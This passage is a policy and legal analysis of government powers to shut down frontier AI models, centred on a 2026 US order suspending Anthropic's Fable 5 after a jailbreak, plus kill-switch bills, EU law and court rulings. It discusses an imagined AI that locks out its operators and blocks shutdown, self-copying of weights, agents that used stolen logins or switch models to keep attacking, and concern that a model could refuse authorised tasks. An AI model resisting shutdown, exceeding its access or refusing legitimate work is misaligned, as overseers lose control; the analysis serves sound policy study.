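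The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic, as the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing or internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but it cannot distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from her American colleague. The company therefore cut off everyone, though its other models stayed available.

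The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter, and legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

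At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. Commerce had not consulted other agencies through the usual review, and Kessler said it did not have to.

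The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) puts their number at roughly 100 American institutions. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so most customers went without it for about 19 days. Those who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

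In return, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. It also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

The public was probably no safer during those 19 days. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and all of them completed it. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to any of them that evening. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, but Commerce has published no technical evidence against it. Anthropic also writes that Commerce's testers consider both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the old safeguards do not seem to have justified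 a worldwide ban.

### A power without a standard

Congress wrote export-control law mainly for goods and technical information that leave the country. Under that law's rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that, effective immediately, it needs a licence for some transaction. The department does not have to propose a rule or collect comments first. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

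Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Commerce cited. One permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by customers from a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for cutting off civilian users in Canada.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but how well it fits depends on what Commerce was trying to control. A model's weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, including people the company might need to fix the flaw. Commerce could also treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology if they contained information necessary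 to build a hacking tool. That would be a reason to block those answers, but a weak reason to stop foreign customers from using the model for unrelated work, such as spreadsheets.

The hardest claim to defend is that using the model over the internet is itself an export. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, which is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. *Harvard Law Review* adds that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce's own rules also do not treat sharing object code, the compiled program a computer runs, with foreigners on American soil as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the original source code. That exemption would weaken any argument from Commerce that online use is an export because foreign rivals can distil a model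 from its answers.

Rozenshtein's larger complaint would remain even if a court accepted all three theories. He calls the June order a "standardless export letter" and argues that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. The settlement did not resolve this. Maldonado points out that the two sides negotiated it in private letters, so nobody else knows how dangerous a model must be to trigger such an order or what repair would end one. Rival developers learned mainly that they could receive a similar order. Kessler told the House that they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary testing programme.

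Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

Lieu sees the episode as an argument for his bill, because the federal government had to improvise with a trade instrument that had no risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would add intermediate options and a list of triggers. But an order under the bill, like the June letter, would have no expiry date.

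### The European Commission's version

The European Union has put a similar power into a statute, the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it may request that a developer meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

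Before requesting measures to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. It may first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can close the case by accepting binding commitments. It must also show the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June. But the Act is vaguer about withdrawal, its strongest measure, which does not carry the evaluation requirement and need only be "necessary and appropriate".

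The European power also depends on where a model is sold rather than on customers' nationality. A developer could comply by refusing customers in the 27 member states, whom it can identify fairly well from billing and internet addresses, and keep serving everyone else. But the penalty is a fine at the end of a formal process, so a developer willing to pay it could keep a dangerous model on sale for months. The Commission's power is therefore much better suited to dealing with a model whose safeguards are persistently weak than to stopping an attack in progress.

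### What an order can physically stop

Anthropic could obey the June order quickly because it controlled access to the models. Officials would find it harder to shut down models that run elsewhere. The June order supports the timing in the table's first row, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Where the model is | Who can act | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on its developer's servers | The developer | Minutes to hours | Programs the model has already sent elsewhere |
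| With several cloud companies | The developer and each cloud company | Hours | The model at any company that has not acted |
| In copied or stolen weights | Whoever finds the machines | Days, or never | The whole model, probably without its safeguards |
| In published weights | Download sites and hosting companies | Hours for new downloads | Every copy already downloaded |
| In agents at work on outside systems | The developer, then the owners of those systems | Minutes for the model, weeks for the clean-up | Stolen logins and planted code |

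#### On the developer's own servers

A request to a hosted model goes through a gateway, which checks the customer's account and passes the request to a group of chips that hold the weights in memory. An engineer can close the gateway with one setting and stop all new requests. Tasks already in progress may continue until someone ends the programs running on the chips. Ending those programs also stops the developer's internal copies, which may not use the customer gateway. Deleting the weights after that would add little and would destroy evidence that investigators need.

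A shutdown is difficult when the system resists it. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner essay by a group of lawyers and technologists, imagines an AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. The essay presents this scenario as science fiction that makes for bad policy, but a badly designed switch would fail to handle it. If the shutdown command runs on the same servers and uses the same passwords as the model, a model that has taken over the servers could also block the command. Staff at the data centre could still disconnect the network or cut the power if someone had given them the authority and a telephone number to call.

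Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Shutdowns can be slow even when a system is not evading control. OpenAI needed about two and a half hours to stop its runaway training run in September.

#### With several cloud companies

Fable 5 was also on sale through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Depending on the contracts, a developer in this position may be able to withdraw its model from every cloud itself, or it may have to ask each company to do so. The slowest company then determines when the shutdown is complete. Suppose a developer and three cloud companies each have a 95% chance of finishing within an hour, independently of one another. The chance that all four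 do so is

0.95^4 ≈ 81%.

An official who serves an order only on the developer therefore needs to know everywhere the model runs and whom to call at each place.

Orders to data centres face a similar problem. In Britain, a proposed amendment would create emergency shutdown powers, though the government has not endorsed it. A-Team Insight explains that such a power could work for a system concentrated in British data centres, but a distributed application might keep running elsewhere after one site closed. Cloud software is designed to do this because customers pay for services that stay available when a data centre fails.

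#### Copied or stolen weights

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, makes a file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

(8 × 10^12) ÷ (10 × 10^9) = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to the June letter, so a thief, or a model copying itself, could be finished long before an order took effect.

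Running the copy takes little hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some memory for running the model. A developer needs tens of thousands of chips to serve millions of customers, but a criminal group would need only enough for its own use. A chip registry would be useless for finding 16 chips among millions.

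The developer's switch has no effect on those machines, and neither do its classifiers, which run on the developer's servers. Police could seize the machines if they found them, and a cloud company could suspend them if the thief had rented them. An expert quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* argues that a kill switch assumes a central point of control that AI does not have. That is true once someone has copied the weights, but in June one company could still cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide. Security rules can prevent a theft that no later order can undo, so officials have a strong reason to protect weights before an emergency.

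#### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as a theft, but it is lawful and reaches far more people. The developer and sites such as Hugging Face can stop new downloads, but they can't stop people from using copies they already have.

An order would still have some effect, because many people don't own suitable chips and use open-weight models through a hosting company. A government could order the large hosts in its territory to stop offering them. Casual users would then lose access, while determined ones would move to their own machines or a foreign host. Honest hospitals and firms would mostly obey, so the people officials were worried about would make up a larger share of the remaining users.

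Because of this limit, Maldonado would put any required tests for open-weight models before publication. She would also require officials to show that a capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems before they restrict an American hosted model. Applied strictly, this test might have prevented the June order, given how many other models completed the exploit. But it would also let a single open-weight model with a dangerous ability stop officials from restricting any hosted model with the same ability, even if the hosted model is easier to use and reaches many more people. A better test would be how much extra harm the hosted model makes possible.

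#### Agents at work on outside systems

An agent is a loop between a model and an ordinary program. The model writes a command, the program runs it on a computer and sends back the result, and the model writes the next command. When a developer cuts off the model, the loop stops, usually within seconds, but this doesn't undo what the program has already done. A stolen password still works, and a planted program will still run on schedule without the model.

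*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, notes that in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents were active on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. A kill switch could have ended the activity on the first day if someone had noticed it. By the fourth day, the owners of each service also had to find out what the agents had changed, which an order to OpenAI could not do for them.

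An attacker can also build an agent that keeps working after its model is shut down. Many agent programs let their owner list a second model to use when the first does not respond. This is sensible for a hospital, but a criminal's agent that lost Fable 5 during an attack could also switch to an open-weight model a second later. The attack might weaken but continue.

A sudden shutdown can itself cause damage. If an agent is moving patient records between two databases when its model is shut down, it may leave the records split between them. An emergency order could instead require agents to finish or reverse their current step and then stop, unless even a few minutes' delay would be too dangerous.

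Companies have to know which agents they have before they can shut them down. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. A House bill of 15 September, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute develop standards and best practices for controlling agents. For agents, this may be more useful than a kill switch.

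### What the users lose

Maldonado writes that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. This is second-hand evidence that hospitals used the model, and it does not show that any patient was harmed. The harm would depend on what a hospital used the model for. A hospital that used it to draft letters would have lost some time, while one that relied on it to monitor its network at night would have been more exposed to attack.

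The cost to the developer is easier to estimate. At $1.9 million a day, Developer A would lose about $36 million in sales over 19 days offline. Its customers could lose more, and the Kill Switch Act offers them no compensation.

Cyber defenders objected most loudly in June. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). He said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* sets out the defenders' main argument, that attackers can turn to open-source models, foreign models or older techniques, while defenders who obey the law lose their best tool.

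This argument is compatible with Anthropic's finding that eight other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, but only because the two claims concern different abilities. The Amazon technique got Fable 5 to do routine work that many models can do, so defenders should have been able to use another model for the same work. Mythos 5, by Anthropic's account, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and its trusted partners had no equal substitute. The order therefore harmed defenders most by cutting off Mythos 5, which those partners were already using under supervision and to which the jailbreak of Fable 5 was least relevant.

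Maldonado argues that the order led foreign customers to see American AI as something Washington can cut off without warning, which helps Chinese developers whose open weights nobody can recall. Critics make the same case against Lieu's bill. But the June order shows that Washington can already cut foreigners off, or at least try to, so rejecting the bill would not restore their trust. A statute that defined when officials may act, and required some notice to foreign customers in ordinary cases, might restore a little of it.

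### The switch as a target

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the required switch a backdoor. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in that mechanism. The article accepts that the comparison has limits, since the chip weakened the secrecy of messages, while a shutdown switch threatens the availability of a service. It argues that both deliberately create a weak point, and that banks, power grids and water systems would come to depend on the switch.

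The objection is overstated in one respect. The bill requires a developer to be able to stop its own model, which any company that runs a service on its own servers can already do. Anthropic didn't need a special device to do so in June. The bill also wouldn't let Homeland Security shut down a model directly, since the Secretary would have to order the company to do it.

The more realistic danger is a false order or a dishonest employee. An attacker trying to disable the AI defences of 200 hospitals could forge a letter from the Secretary, send it late on a Friday and demand compliance within 90 minutes. A company facing a fine of $20 million a day might obey first and check afterwards. To prevent this, Homeland Security could sign its orders cryptographically and confirm them by calling a number that both sides had agreed in advance. The developer could require two people to approve a full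 shutdown, which would add a few minutes, and let one person block a single account without delay.

### False alarms

Serious emergencies will be rare, so most alarms will be false even if the monitoring is good. Suppose the law covers 50 models, each of which sets off a false alarm once every 1,000 days, and one real emergency happens every ten years. Over a decade there would be

50 × 3,650 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 183

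false alarms for one real one, so an alarm would be right about 0.5% of the time. Making false alarms ten times rarer would still leave 18 for every real emergency.

Even at those odds, an alarm can justify a narrow order. In the earlier hospital example, the threshold was 0.25% for blocking administrator access and 2.5% for a complete block. An alarm that is right 0.5% of the time would therefore justify the first but not the second. Officials could gather evidence while the narrow order was in force.

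The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials would be so restrained. Every AI model, like all software, has vulnerabilities that need patching, and the institute asks whether each one will now be grounds for a shutdown. The worry is reasonable given the June order, in which Commerce went directly to the widest measure over what may have been a minor flaw and had no graduated procedure to follow.

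Maldonado proposes a series of steps based on how software companies handle security flaws. The government would first disclose the jailbreak to the developer in confidence and set a deadline for repairing the safeguards. If that failed, officials could require the developer to block the dangerous behaviour or limit the model to vetted customers. They would order a full shutdown only if there was a credible risk of catastrophe. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June shows that at least one of the intermediate steps was workable. These steps could take too long during a fast attack, so officials would need permission to skip them and a duty to explain why they did.

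Officials also need a way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools,
- how many kinds of attack it works for,
- how little skill and effort it takes to use, and
- how easily people can find out about it.

As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. But a developer has an incentive to score its own product's flaws low, so a regulator would need to check the scores or assign them itself.

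### Doing the legal minimum

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use Lieu's bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He also expects a mandate to create a false baseline of safety, with companies doing only what the government requires instead of competing to be safer. He thinks the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. He also raises free speech objections.

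His first point is sound for stolen weights, open-weight models and damage that agents have already done. It is much weaker for a model that is still attacking from its developer's servers, where the June shutdown took only hours. The point about competition depends on what companies do without a mandate. A weak federal standard might encourage some companies to relax if most already had tested, independent switches, but if many don't, even a modest standard would be an improvement. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that a mandate would not by itself make AI secure but would set an emergency baseline and give customers controls they could verify. His company sells security products, so he may be inclined to favour such rules, but customers do have a problem, because they cannot see whether a developer's switch works.

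The *Washington Examiner* essay calls for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience in place of a kill switch. All three would reduce the number of emergencies, and resilience would also limit the damage when one happened. But a developer could adopt all three and still need a switch, because none of them stops a model that has passed its tests and is now misbehaving.

### Fallback models and rehearsals

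Customers can do a lot to limit the harm from a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that firms keep a redundant system that can switch to another model immediately. Guccione told ITPro that a shutdown puts smaller companies' operations at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on a single frontier model.

A fallback has to be independent of the model it replaces. When Fable 5 refuses a request, Anthropic sends it to its older model Opus 4.8, which stayed available in June because the order named only the two newest models. An order against the whole company would have removed Opus 4.8 too. A model that another developer had distilled from the first might share its fault, and under the FRONTIER Act the same order could cover it. The safest choice is a model from another developer, on another cloud,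 though that costs more and may do the job less well. Even this could fail if thousands of customers switched to the same replacement at once and there were too few chips to run it.

Rehearsals would reveal such problems early. A hospital could list every task that depends on the model, as Guccione advises, then disconnect the model for an hour on a quiet night to see which tasks fail. Developers could hold joint drills with their cloud companies and largest customers, and time how long the slowest host takes. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian legislators that an off-switch consists of technical, institutional and legal capabilities, and that governments have to build them before they decide whether to use them, according to openparliament.ca. He has a far larger project in mind, an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development,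 but his description also fits these smaller preparations.

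## Constitutional limits and the risk of abuse

Developers would challenge any of these powers in court soon after officials first used it. Congress has enacted none of the proposals, so no court has ruled on them. Judges would have to reason from older cases about film censors, hotels, coal mines and steel mills.

### Permits and prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it reaches an audience. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order closing a newspaper, and judges have since presumed prior restraints unconstitutional. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 model law an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". thezvi, who quotes him, replied that such critics cry wolf about every bill, though he accepts that they often point to real problems. His reply does not address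 the legal argument, which is serious.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court allowed such licensing only if the censor decides within a short fixed time, goes to court itself to keep a film off the screen, and proves its case there, and if the court rules promptly. The 2024 draft reverses most of these conditions. A developer could wait up to 60 days for each permit, and would have to show that its model was safe and start the appeal itself after a refusal. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court also rejected licensing rules that leave officials free to favour speakers they like, and the draft lets officials weigh an applicant's reputation. If releasing a model counts as speech, the draft as written would almost certainly fail a constitutional challenge.

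### Code, weights and answers as speech

The dispute over whether code is speech began with encryption. In the 1990s the State Department classed encryption software as a weapon, so Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish a program he had written. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) two of three appeals judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. The case is a weak precedent for the claim that code is speech, though people often cite it, because the court withdrew the opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

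Later courts agreed that code can be speech but still let governments restrict it. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that judges must also consider what the code can do. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did when run. Such a restriction faces a milder test, under which it must serve an important public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden much more speech than that interest requires.

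Supporters of permits would argue that programmers read source code, but nobody can read a trillion model weights, and developers publish weights so that others can run them. The *Bernstein* judges left open whether the First Amendment protects even the machine-readable form of an ordinary program. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but still accepted the government's security reasons.

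Opponents have a better argument about a model's answers, because people read them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as the company's own expression, and a developer makes somewhat similar choices when it trains a model to answer in a certain way. Lower courts have been cautious about extending this reasoning. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

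Whether refusing a permit raises a free-speech problem may depend on which danger officials cite. A law against AI agents breaking into hospital networks regulates conduct and has little to do with ideas. But if officials refuse a permit because a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the refusal depends on the information the model gives people. Federal law already bans teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends or knows that the information will be used for a violent crime. A developer refused a permit would usually have no such intent.

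A training permit is easier to defend than a release permit because nobody is communicating with an audience yet. It could still be challenged, though. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink newspapers used, even though the tax burdened only the tools of speech.

A court would probably uphold a narrow permit requirement for hosted models that can act on computers, if officials had to decide within about two weeks and a judge could quickly review a refusal. Whether a court would uphold a ban on publishing weights is much less certain, because no appeals court has settled whether weights are speech. This uncertainty is a problem for supporters of permits, because their case is strongest for open-weight models.

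### Registries, reports and inspections

A duty to report chip purchases is much easier to defend under the Constitution. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of customers' transactions and report large ones. A company has no right to refuse on the ground that its records might incriminate it. Courts also accept duties to disclose plain commercial facts, such as a serial number or an address, more readily than duties to publish opinions. A chip registry is therefore less open to challenge on that point than the state laws that require a developer to publish its views on catastrophic risk.

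Inspection raises a harder problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because hotels could not contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker without risking arrest. A court could have accepted SB 1047's requirement that cloud companies give customer records to the attorney general if companies could contest a request first. Penalising them for refusing before they had that chance would have had the same flaw as the hotel rule.

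The government's usual reply is that some industries are so closely regulated that inspectors need no warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987), about a yard that dismantled cars, requires three things for this:

- a substantial public interest,
- a need for surprise or frequent inspections, and
- a statute that limits when, where and what inspectors may search.

In *Patel* the Court counted only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels because nothing about running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. Data centres have no long history of close regulation. The government could argue that frontier training is as dangerous as mining, but that argument would be weaker for a centre that uses the same kind of chips to host shops' websites.

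A registry could work without routine warrantless inspections. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an inspector can get a warrant without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that the site was chosen under a neutral plan, such as a random draw. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise. If Congress required warrants except in emergencies, it would give up little and avoid a lawsuit that the government might lose.

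### Hearings before and after an emergency order

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those procedures.

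Courts have long let the government act without a prior hearing in a real emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize rotten poultry from a cold store without one, since the owner could sue afterwards. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to an AI shutdown. It upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt a dangerous mine at once, partly because the law set specific standards for doing so and gave the operator a prompt hearing afterwards. The operator could also ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

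In the earlier hospital example, waiting 48 hours for a hearing before issuing the order would allow $960 million of damage if the attack were real. Blocking the model for those 48 hours over a false alarm would cost $24 million. Given those figures, a judge would readily excuse the lack of a prior hearing.

The Kill Switch Act's hearing after an order is weak, because the Secretary who issued the order also reconsiders it, so the review is not neutral. The right to go to a federal appeals court may be enough for the bill to satisfy due process, but only if that court can act within days. The FRONTIER Act's hearing before the Commerce Department is closer to what the Supreme Court approved in *Hodel*. A developer could also raise a due process claim in court while a provisional order was in force.

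### Compensation for weights and lost business

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that this covers movable goods, in that case raisins, as well as land. It had already ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. If officials used the 2024 model law to seize A's weights for government work, they would probably owe A their value, even if A kept a copy and the harm came from exposing its secrets. The price would be difficult to set because frontier weights are rarely sold, and A's $216 million computing bill is only a rough guide.

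The government often owes no compensation when it destroys or closes something dangerous. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards without paying for them. A federal appeals court reached a similar result in 2013, after a New Jersey town closed a flea market for about five months while crews searched the site for unexploded shells. A would therefore probably not recover the $86 million it could lose in a 45-day shutdown of a faulty model. The rival whose weights officials seized because of A's fault would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

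The 2025 model law would compensate innocent parties more generously than the Constitution requires. A takings claim does not stop an order, however. The owner gets money later, perhaps after years in court, which could be too late for a small company.

### The President without a statute

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Justice Jackson's separate opinion set out the test courts still use. A President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

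If Congress passed the Kill Switch Act, an order under it would fall in Justice Jackson's strongest category of presidential power, where the President acts with Congress's authorization. A President who ordered an AI company to close its servers today without relying on a statute would be, at best, in Jackson's "twilight zone", where the President's authority is uncertain. The June order to Anthropic avoided this problem by invoking export-control law, so the dispute became whether that law covered hosted models.

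Courts may read such laws narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an emergency statute that lets the President "regulate" imports does not let him impose tariffs. A developer could similarly argue that a power to license exports does not include shutting down an online service for Americans.

### How much Congress may leave to an agency

All the federal drafts would let officials fill in important details, which Supreme Court rulings since 2022 have made legally riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic or political importance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A judge would therefore decide whether the Hugging Face breach fell within the Kill Switch Act's exception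 for "structured testing", without automatically deferring to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

Neither case stops Congress from explicitly delegating power. The 2024 model law states that Congress intends the new agency to reduce major security risks by "any and all of the methods" in the act, and expressly allows the agency to make policy judgments. thezvi reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute attacked this section as an attempt to avoid checks by Congress and the courts. The section is a sensible response to the Court's demand for clear authorisation, although it would not protect a rule that broke another part of the law.

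Congress must also give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court used this doctrine to strike down statutes in the 1930s but has upheld nearly every delegation since, including the one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FRONTIER Act's instruction to cover models that present catastrophic risk should pass easily. The Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable to challenge because it lets the Secretary change the $100 million and $500 million thresholds for almost any relevant reason, but it would probably survive too. *Consumers' Research* also supports using private auditors as long as a public official makes the final decision, which the 2025 model law requires.

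Two other clauses in the 2024 draft are harder to defend. One would stop a court from setting aside a stricter definition or scoring rule unless there was "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so posed no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A developer could rarely prove the absence of risk, so most cases would depend on whether the agency had exceeded its authority. The other clause calls for courts to amend any unconstitutional part of the act instead of striking it out. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic whom thezvi quotes, took it to mean that AI is too scary for the Constitution to apply. thezvi thinks it is good law because it preserves what Congress wanted. Judges usually refuse to rewrite statutes, but in 1971 the Supreme Court read deadlines into a customs law on obscene imports so that it would satisfy *Freedman*. A court could conceivably do the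 same for a permit law, though Congress would be wiser to write the deadlines itself.

The Kill Switch Act's fines could face a separate challenge. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) held that an agency could not impose fines for securities fraud without a jury, because the charge resembled an old common-law claim. A duty to maintain a shutdown switch has no obvious common-law equivalent, which helps the government, but a developer facing fines of $20 million a day would certainly argue that it is entitled to a jury.

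### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The best evidence on political abuse comes from a contract dispute. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

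On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon wrote its four-page justification on 2 March and made the formal designation the next day. On 4 March the official who wrote the justification emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

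Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked these actions on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted anyway. Lin found that it had not proved this, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and officials raised a supply-chain risk only after the argument became public.

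Lin also found a violation of due process. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and could have explained this if asked. Lin relied partly on *Hesai*, an August 2026 decision on a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That decision requires the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and let a company reply before labelling it a security risk, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. The Pentagon treated a vendor's supposed ability to switch off its model as a threat, but the Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to have that ability.

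Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's *Youngstown* claim. Anthropic had cited a few procurement statutes in passing, and Lin held that this did not show that the President had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies what to stop using. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

A second court then reached a different result under a different statute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under section 4713 of the federal procurement code. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the statute depends on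 "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. Its ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but does not support a government-wide ban.

Much of this result depended on how the majority read the words "otherwise manipulate". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, objects that the majority took them to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, an openly stated restriction could count as a security risk. The majority also treated the Pentagon's procedural failures as harmless because a hearing would not have changed the Secretary's mind. That rule is troubling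 when bias is suspected, because an official who has already decided is the least likely to be swayed by a hearing.

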